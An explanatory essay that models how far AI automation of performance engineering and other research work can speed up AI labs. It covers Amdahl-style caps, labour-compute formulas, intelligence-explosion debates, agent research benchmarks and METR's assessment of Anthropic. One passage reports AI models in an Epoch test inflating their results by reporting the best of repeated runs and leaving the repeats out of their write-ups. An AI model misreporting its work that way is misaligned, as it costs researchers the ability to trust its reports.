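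The middle figure is the most reasonable one for a leading lab, but it includes some savings that human engineers would have found later without AI. If they would have made the code 1.1 times as fast over the same period, automation's own contribution would be 1.14x.

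## Can more experiments make up for scarce human judgement?

Once AI does the performance engineering, a lab has both more staff time and more effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's commentary on researcher uplift, combines the two gains in one formula:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the researcher uplift, compute is the factor by which experiment compute has grown, and the result is how many times as fast research becomes. The exponents add up to 1 because staff who worked twice as fast, with twice the experiment compute, would do the same research in half the time. Doubling labour alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast.

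### What the two gains add up to

Suppose performance engineering is 10% of a lab's work and AI does it instantly, so researcher uplift reaches its cap of 1.11. Suppose also that faster code raises effective compute by 20%, a little below the middle estimate of 1.25x for a leading lab. By the formula, the extra staff time speeds up research by about 6% and the extra compute by about 9%, which together make research 1.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress goes 2/3 × 1.15 + 1/3 = 1.10 times as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, attributes only half of recent progress to software, which would make overall progress 1.08 times as fast.

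The labour and compute gains don't overlap if the labour figure is Amdahl's cap. That cap includes only the hours staff save on tuning they used to do, while the 20% compute gain comes largely from extra tuning that nobody would have done by hand. The higher cap of 1.23 for a lab that changes its mix of work (σ = 0.5) already includes the value of extra tuning, so combining it with the compute gain would count the same tuning twice.

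Faster training code also makes the final training run effectively larger, but training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 20% gain equals only about six weeks of growth.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order.

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Gain from staff time | Gain from compute | Research progress | Overall AI progress | Effective compute needed to double research progress alone |
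|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 8% | 6% | 1.14x | 1.09x | 10.1x |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 6% | 9% | 1.15x | 1.10x | 4.7x |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 3% | 14% | 1.17x | 1.12x | 2.7x |

Research progress hardly changes between the rows, because exponents that add up to 1 keep the result between the two gains, 1.11 and 1.20.

The last column varies much more. With Greenblatt's preferred exponents, a lab would need 4.7 times as much effective compute to double its research progress through compute alone. Better code could give a lab at 40% utilisation at most 2.5 times as much, which would make research 1.51 times as fast. To double research progress with better code alone, a lab would have to start below about 21% utilisation and reach the chips' peak.

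Spending offers a rough check on the exponents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a lab divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, though labour's share of research alone was probably higher because some of the remaining cost was for final training runs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a compute exponent of about two-thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Both figures suggest that compute deserves somewhat more weight than Greenblatt gives it, which would slightly raise the value of faster kernels and lower the value of the freed staff time.

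### More experiments or a shorter wait

A lab can use extra compute to finish more experiments each month (higher throughput) or to get each result sooner (lower latency). Buying chips mostly raises throughput. Faster code improves both if each experiment keeps the same number of chips. For example, an experiment that took 12 hours might take 10, which also frees its chips two hours earlier. Greenblatt's formula doesn't distinguish between throughput and latency. He accepts that faster compute is better than more compute running in parallel, but doubts that this changes much in practice.

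Throughput helps most when researchers have many independent ideas that take little compute to test, and in that case more experiments can replace judgement. Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas a month and 5% of them improve the model. With 20% more throughput, it would test 120 and find six improvements instead of five. A research lead with better judgement, whose choices worked 6% of the time, would also find six with the original 100 tests.

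Extra tests are a poorer substitute for judgement if researchers are already good at ranking their ideas, because the extra 20 tests go to ideas ranked below the first 100. If those ideas work half as often, the lab finds 5.5 improvements a month instead of six. The gain is smaller still when only the best variant counts, as in choosing a learning rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 random tries is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 120 is 2.57.

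Better judgement can speed up AI research far more than any plausible gain in compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times. If that refers to research progress, a lab would need 54 times as much effective compute to get the same gain from chips. The survey is small and the answers are guesses, but even a twofold gain from better judgement would be more than kernel tuning could achieve at most leading labs.

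Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when compute is scarce, an automated researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best people adds nothing, because there are already equally good experiments waiting to run. Faster kernels loosen that constraint a little by freeing compute to test ideas that were previously just below the cutoff.

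Latency matters more when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose a researcher runs ten experiments in a row. Each takes three days, and the researcher then takes a day to study the result and design the next one, so the chain takes 40 days. Extra chips don't shorten it unless each experiment can use more of them. Code that runs 1.2 times as fast cuts each run to 2.5 days and the chain to 35 days, a speedup of 1.14. If the runs took no time, ten days of human work would remain, so the chain could be at most four times as fast.

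Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes such experiments as having serial depth. More compute lets a lab run more streams of experiments in parallel, but shortening each stream takes better technology, such as faster chips. Faster kernels also shorten each stream, which is a reason to value a 20% gain from code slightly above 20% more chips.

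Faster code may not help researchers if their experiments finish outside working hours. A 12-hour experiment that starts at 6 pm finishes at 6 am. With code 1.2 times as fast it finishes at 4 am, but the researcher still reads the result at 9. The same speedup can help with a nine-hour run that starts at 9 am. Instead of finishing at 6 pm, when many people have left, it finishes at 4:30 pm, in time for the researcher to start another run overnight. An AI agent that could read the results and launch the next run at any hour could use all the time saved.

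### When neither helps

Extra results don't help if nobody has time to interpret them. Suppose a team can study 50 results a week and its cluster already produces 50. With code 1.2 times as fast, the cluster produces 60, and after ten weeks 100 results are waiting. The team would do better to keep running 50 experiments a week and use the extra capacity to make each one 20% larger or to repeat the doubtful ones. That makes the results more reliable, but it helps less than 20% more findings would.

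If a lab waits two weeks for human raters to compare two models, or for managers to agree on the next architecture, faster kernels don't shorten the wait. They also don't help a team whose benchmark fails to predict how well a model works for users, because 120 experiments on that benchmark will mislead the team as badly as 100.

More experiments also need more coordination. Trammell points out that two research teams doing the same work learn hardly more than one. Progress therefore depends on how well a lab can split research into different tasks, run them in parallel and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and treats it as a separate limit alongside the amount of labour and compute. Running 20% more experiments probably won't bring a lab to this limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading labs' staff grew two- to threefold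 a year between 2023 and 2025, and that growth must have been much harder to coordinate than 20% more experiments.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology can speed up research by getting more AI research work out of each chip or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Faster kernels mainly do the first. In the paper's model, research tasks are complements, so a shortage of one kind of work limits the value of all the others. Once the tasks that only people can do are the main cause of delay, more AI work per chip adds little.

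### Can compute replace staff?

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between staff and experiment compute. This σ is different from the one between performance engineering and other staff work. If the σ between staff and compute is below 1, speeding up staff work eventually leaves staff waiting for experiments.

People who study AI progress disagree strongly about σ, but its value makes almost no difference to a gain as small as the one in the worked example. The table changes only σ and keeps the weights at 0.55 and 0.45.

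| σ between staff and compute | Research progress with uplift 1.11 and compute 1.2x | Effective compute needed to double research progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11x | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.15x | impossible |
| 0.7 | 1.15x | 7.2x |
| 1 | 1.15x | 4.7x |
| 2.58 | 1.15x | 3.6x |

At σ = 0, research speeds up only as much as the slower-growing of staff and compute allows, so any compute beyond 1.11x is wasted. At the other values in the table, neither holds the other back much, because they have grown by similar amounts. The dispute becomes important when one grows several times over and the other doesn't.

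*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be good substitutes. This method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

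Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the largest models, instead of compute. These experiments need more compute as models grow, so their price rose faster than wages even though compute got cheaper. On this measure, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean staff can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

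The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A wrong but constant ratio would matter little, but they warn that the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

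Performance engineering looks less useful in the version based on near-frontier experiments, because faster code may not add any such experiments. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as the final training run. If the lab uses faster code to make the final run 1.2 times as large, each useful experiment also becomes 1.2 times as large, so the chips can run only as many as before. With Greenblatt's exponents, research in the worked example would then go 1.06 times as fast instead of 1.15. If σ were also 0, research would go no faster.

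Forethought replies that researchers may not need experiments close to the frontier, because they can often extrapolate from smaller ones. It adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

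The evidence on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments is mixed. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite research that put algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, at 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 times at small scale. If many improvements work only in large models, small experiments will miss them. Labs may also have looked for such improvements because they expected their models to keep growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from several universities and AI companies, also calls the evidence on compute mixed and asks for more data.

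A compute gain between zero and the full 9% is reasonable for kernels. Labs run many small experiments, and these clearly need less compute time with faster kernels. But a lab that uses the whole gain to train a larger final model gets fewer extra experiments than the formula implies.

### The argument from slow companies

People who expect automation to greatly speed up research often use a thought experiment about three AI companies with the same total compute. The first is like a leading lab of the near future. Compared with it, the slow company has a fifth as many staff, each with a fiftieth of the working time and none better than the median. The automated company has 50 times as many staff, each with 50 times the working time and all among the best in the world.

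Most people would expect the slow company to do very badly. Supporters of the argument guess that the normal company could match a week of the slow company's progress in a tenth of the time or less. They argue that the step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as big, so the automated company should do research at least 10 times faster than the normal one, and perhaps 20 times faster.

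The conclusion depends on σ. If only working time changes, by a factor of fifty, and the weights come from Greenblatt's formula, then at σ = 1 the slow company's research goes 8.6 times slower than normal and the automated company's goes 8.6 times faster. At σ = 0.7, the slow company's research goes 17 times slower, but the automated company's goes only four times faster. Someone can therefore agree that slowing people down would be a disaster and still expect only a modest benefit from speeding them up.

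Supporters reply that there is no reason to think today's balance between people and compute is special. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could make the same argument about a company staffed by us, and they would be wrong to expect little from it. Critics answer that labs have adapted their methods to their current balance. A slow company suddenly given the equivalent of 625,000 H100s per researcher wouldn't know what to do with them, but one that had always had that much compute would have automated its experiments years earlier and would do much better. Supporters also note that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without a shortage of either people or compute halting progress. However, staff numbers were growing too, and the labs had years to adjust.

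The thought experiment assumes that all research work speeds up at once. Automating performance engineering alone moves a lab from 1 to about 1.11, and in that range a σ of 0.7 and a σ of 1 give almost identical answers.

### Would automated research speed itself up?

The compute dispute began with the broader question of whether AI that does all AI research would make progress faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it might. In its simple model, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers, the two researchers write them in 1.5 months instead of two, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. If it takes six papers, they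 need three months, and progress slows down.

Progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort. Forethought's best guess from past data was between 1 and 4 doublings, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. Ho and Whitfill made a larger correction. If compute has an exponent of about two-thirds and can't grow, doubling the number of AI researchers produces only a third of a doubling in research effort. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 before this correction, so dividing by three gives 0.4 to 0.6.

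Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the opposing case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments drive progress. They also cite an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and think a value that low would end any software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. They add that better libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research, with only marginal effects on its pace.

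Forethought replies that the manufacturing figure comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so using it to predict the effect of thousands of times more labour is a huge extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise. If σ were about 0.7, and labour and compute counted equally, progress could never speed up more than about sixfold, however many brilliant AI researchers a lab had. Forethought finds a limit below tenfold implausible, since such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the code. But it bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers, and someone who thinks experiments are essential could accept the low limit.

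The evidence from past tools is weaker now than when Erdil and Barnett wrote, because AI has since taken over most of the coding at leading labs.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Erdil and Barnett accept that σ might be 1 or more in AI research, although they think an explosion is unlikely. Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, and says it isn't sure how much it disagrees with Epoch AI.

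Performance engineering can't produce this kind of runaway growth. Faster kernels let a lab run more AI agents, which can write still faster kernels, but this loop ends when the kernels reach the chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They estimate that AI research as a whole would keep accelerating on its own only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by about 15%. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, which they consider very likely an overestimate, the gain since early 2025 would be about 9% per point. However, they think the gain per point is rising.

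Labs could narrow down σ before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. At σ = 1 and Greenblatt's exponents, the answers should be about 1.46, 1.37 and 2, and the first two multiply to give the third. At σ = 0.5, they would be 1.38, 1.29 and 2, and the first two multiply to only 1.78. Few managers could estimate their progress that precisely, so a lab would need to collect many answers, or give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve.

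## What work is left to people, and is it shrinking?

The cap of 1.18 assumes that the work in the other 85 of the lab's 100 weeks takes people as long as before. At leading labs, AI already does part of that work, which raises the cap, but it also creates new work for people, which lowers it.

### The other 85 weeks

Suppose a team wonders whether a new way of ordering the training data would improve its models. Someone has to decide that the question deserves a few weeks of work when a dozen others need the same people and chips. Someone then plans the experiment by choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with and how many times to repeat each run. An engineer writes the code, a colleague reviews it, and someone watches the jobs. If the new ordering comes out 0.4% better, the team has to work out whether the gain is real or the result of chance or a bug, and whether it would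 hold in a model a hundred times larger. A manager then decides whether to use the new ordering in the next big training run.

Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought AI would take over engineering more easily than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

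Even well-defined tasks often need a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish without human help. The rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing inference and serving code, which overlaps with performance engineering.

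Converting a success rate into a speedup requires an assumption about how much of a person's time each attempt takes. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, and that handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. At a 13% success rate the average task takes 0.5 + 0.87 × 6 = 5.7 hours, a speedup of 1.05. At 35% it takes 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.36, and at 79% it takes 1.8 hours, a speedup of 3.4. Assuming that half an hour is enough to notice a failure is reasonable for a kernel with a timing test but optimistic for an analysis with no known answer. The agents also use compute that the lab could use for experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents.

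### Choosing the next step

Research is largely a series of small decisions about what to try next, and Anthropic has tested whether Claude makes them better than its researchers do. It looked at coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher set off on a detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred the one from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

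The sample favours the model because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been good. The models won only about 20% of the time in the repeat test.

The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do on ordinary decisions. If one decision in ten were a detour, Mythos Preview's suggestions would beat the researchers' about 24% of the time. Detours would have to make up about two-thirds of decisions for that to reach half. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the Claude judge may prefer how newer Claude models write.

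Claude can save researchers time even if its suggestions are usually worse than theirs. Suppose detours take up a fifth of research time, and researchers ask Claude for a second opinion at every step. If they always recognise the better suggestion, they avoid 64% of the detours and save 13% of their time, a speedup of 1.15 for this part of the work. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers who could always recognise the better suggestion would already take fewer detours.

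### Running a whole project

Claude's best result on an open problem came from a project with a clear score. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents a question from AI safety research, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

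Agents do much worse when they have to judge for themselves what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

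The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' early ideas. But they tested these on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, dropped them when the results disappointed, and settled for weaker claims. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. When automatic reviews repeatedly rated their papers as not good enough, the agents added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the projects, spent all its money in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

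A study of two papers can't settle much. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Several of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. Still, the grades were so low that a fairer design would probably have led to the same rejections.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test with a numerical score. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method for post-training, the later phase of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method, unknown to both models, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training.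 Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, so a useless method looks like an improvement. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this, but Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Researchers therefore had to check every result. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short of it, so carrying out a known idea also remains difficult.

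These comparisons are demanding because the human methods were successes, and most failed ideas go unpublished. Neither study gave a typical researcher the same budget and deadline. The results show that an agent can't yet replace a good research team, but they are little evidence of how much an agent speeds up a team's work.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested agents on more routine research. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks, each with a working baseline that the agent has to improve using at most 12 hours on an H100. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. That score may be unreachable, so 29.7% doesn't mean that the model is 30% as good as a person. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents often stopped early or tested the wrong ideas, much like those in the study by Kirgis and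 colleagues. But agents are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, had closed 24.9% of the gap.

Planning is difficult for the models too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's regular work, including planning research projects, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two models averaged 65%. In a later round, none of six models met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

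How much this limits a lab depends on how much of its research is open-ended. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such work. If Anthropic is right, AI can already speed up a good part of the 85 weeks, even if it never learns to judge well which problems matter.

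### When one step loads the next

Faster coding means more code to review. Suppose a lab's reviewers have 25 hours a week, each change takes an hour to review, and engineers submit 20 changes a week. If AI doubles the number of changes to 40, the reviewers finish 25 and the backlog grows by 15 a week. The lab merges code only 1.25 times as fast as before, and after eight weeks 120 changes are waiting, nearly five weeks of review.

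Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company tested this automated reviewer on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The engineers who wrote that code had missed all of these bugs, so the tool adds something to human review. It would still have missed the other two-thirds, which is a reason to keep people in the process. The result may not carry over to research code, where a bug often produces a plausible but wrong number and no visible failure.

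Kernels should add less to the human review queue than most code, because much of the checking is automatic. But if a person still needs 30 minutes to review each kernel and AI writes ten times as many, a team that used to produce four a month would spend 20 hours a month on review instead of two.

Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Choosing among 30 promising projects takes longer than choosing among ten, and the most senior people usually make these choices. Claims like those in Epoch AI's test add more work, because a person has to check whether each one is true.

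### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, assumes that AI will automate AI research in stages, making progress 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times as fast. Critics have used Amdahl's law to argue that the later figures are too high. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

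The speedup would be below the cap of 100, because the activities at which AI is only moderately better also take time. If AI did 90% of the work 100 times faster and 9% of it five times faster, with no help on the last 1%, the total time would fall to 0.9 + 1.8 + 1 = 3.7% of the original, a speedup of 27. The 9% would then take almost twice as long as the unaided 1%.

Defenders of the scenario reply that its automated researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best people at any activity that could delay the rest. It also runs in many copies, each about 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as good as people at the ten hard activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which would raise the cap from 100 to 3,000. They think compute would then be the limit.

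Critics answer that for some time there will be activities AI can't do competently at all, and speed doesn't help there. Even a large number of very fast agents may be worth little if they choose experiments badly. The defenders agree, but say such a system hasn't yet reached the scenario's milestone. The two sides then mostly disagree about how long it takes to get from an AI that codes better than anyone to one that can do all of AI research. The scenario's estimate was 1.5 to 10 years if people did the work unaided. Critics think that is too short, because building better models also involves collecting data, testing for safety and many other tasks outside a typical researcher's expertise.

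Automating a single activity would speed up all of research only if the rest of the work had to wait for it. Some people reverse the usual argument from Amdahl's law and suggest that there may be such an activity, one that people are bad at and an AI could do well, but nobody in the dispute has named one. Performance engineering isn't a good candidate at most labs, since it probably takes 10% to 15% of staff time and much of the other work can go on alongside it.

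In the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account of its own acceleration, predicts that people will raise the quality of the work that AI can't yet do. In the lab with 100 weeks of work, freeing 15 weeks lets staff spend 18% more time on each of the other tasks instead of finishing early. If choosing experiments more carefully is worth more than finishing early, the lab gains more than it would from the capped speedup. But some decisions don't improve with more time, and a team may waste the extra time in longer meetings.

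None of these replies raises the cap for a lab that has automated only performance engineering. The defenders' argument holds only if an AI is competent at all of the remaining work, and current models are not.

### Does human effort grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a model of why people stay busy as agents improve. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't infer what the person wants. The person has to specify each novel decision. They also have to check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces, and each of these costs a roughly constant amount of effort per decision: c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is then

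H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort it needs, however good the agent is. A better agent only reduces the effort needed for a task of a given size. Liang compares ν to the part of a program that extra processors can't speed up.

In one simulation, 30% of decisions are novel (ν = 30%), and an ordinary agent needs 84 units of human effort per 100 decisions. About 30 units go to specifying what the person wants, five to checking and 49 to fixing errors. A more capable agent, which makes fewer errors and catches 80% of them itself, needs 36 units, of which 30 still go to specification. Beyond that, greater accuracy saves little effort, and substantial savings require a smaller ν. With the same agent and a ν of 10%, the formula gives about 14 units.

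Kernel tuning is the easy case in this model. The goal is nearly always to produce the same output in less time, so ν is close to zero, and automatic tests make the result easy to check. Open-ended research is the hardest case, because much of it is novel and no test can show whether the conclusion is right. This fits the studies above, in which agents did all the engineering but chose poorly among research directions.

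The model is weaker as a prediction. Liang acknowledges that its proportional growth in effort follows almost directly from its assumptions. If one early decision settles many later ones, effort grows more slowly than the task. If agents learned during a task, effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. ν can also fall from one generation of models to the next, and the rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's next-step test is weak evidence that it is falling. The number in brackets also matters more to a lab's pace than whether effort grows in proportion to the task. Cutting it from 84 to 36 would let the same staff direct 2.3 times as much work.

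### The cap when the remaining work gets faster

Suppose the remaining work as a whole goes R times faster. It then takes (1 − f)/R of the original total, and the speedup with performance engineering fully automated is

cap = R / (1 − f)

If only half of the remaining work gets twice as fast, the remaining work takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of its former time, so R is 1.33. The table repeats this calculation for other cases.

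| What happens to the remaining work | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 15% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Half of it 1.5 times faster | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Half of it 2 times faster | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.90 |
| All of it 1.5 times faster | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 2.14 |
| All of it 2 times faster | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.86 |

A modest speedup of everything else would help the lab more than perfectly automating performance engineering. If performance engineering makes up 15% of the work (f = 15%) and is fully automated, the lab doubles its pace when the rest goes 1.7 times as fast.

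In practice, the speedups differ by task. The next table divides up the lab's 100 weeks using invented but plausible numbers. In this example, AI doubles the speed of other coding and of running jobs, but the extra code makes review take 50% longer.

| Work | Weeks before | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Performance engineering | 15 | 0 |
| Other coding and debugging | 35 | 17.5 |
| Running and monitoring jobs | 10 | 5 |
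| Reviewing code | 5 | 7.5 |
| Choosing questions and planning experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Interpreting results and deciding which to trust | 15 | 15 |
| Meetings and everything else | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

The lab goes 100/65 = 1.54 times as fast. Without automated performance engineering, it would need 80 weeks and go 1.25 times as fast. Automating performance engineering as well therefore multiplies its speed by 1.23, slightly more than the 1.18 from automating it alone, because the other work has already shrunk.

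Choosing, planning and interpreting still take 25 weeks, but the total has fallen from 100 weeks to 65, so their share has risen from 25% to 38%. These are the tasks where evidence that AI can do the work is weakest. They could also take longer. If checking agents' claims doubled the time spent interpreting results, the total would rise from 65 weeks to 80, cancelling the whole gain from automating performance engineering.

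## Do measured speedups at AI labs agree with the bound?

METR released the most detailed outside measurement of a speedup at an AI lab on 5 November 2026. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI. That is far above the cap of 1.18 for a lab that automates only performance engineering with a 15% share. The figures can both be right because Anthropic has automated far more than performance engineering. To compare them, we need to know how much of the doubling came from AI and how much work a lab would have to automate to produce it.

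### What METR measured

A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), the material Anthropic supplied included data on training methods and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

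Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even someone who read the full report might be unsure.

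The public case relies mostly on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview explained the method in April, when the index drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical technique called item response theory estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale, so a model can get a score even if it took only some of the tests. Anthropic plots the scores of models that set a new high against time, picks a breakpoint, and fits one straight line before it and another after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first, so if the index rose 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

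According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimates that progress on AECI since October 2025 has also been 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval for the overall speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3.

Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up, since a company that trails its rivals on some benchmarks can improve quickly by using methods that already work elsewhere.

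A ratio of slopes also assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point at the bottom, which nobody can check directly. In April, Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place its best model precisely on the scale. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

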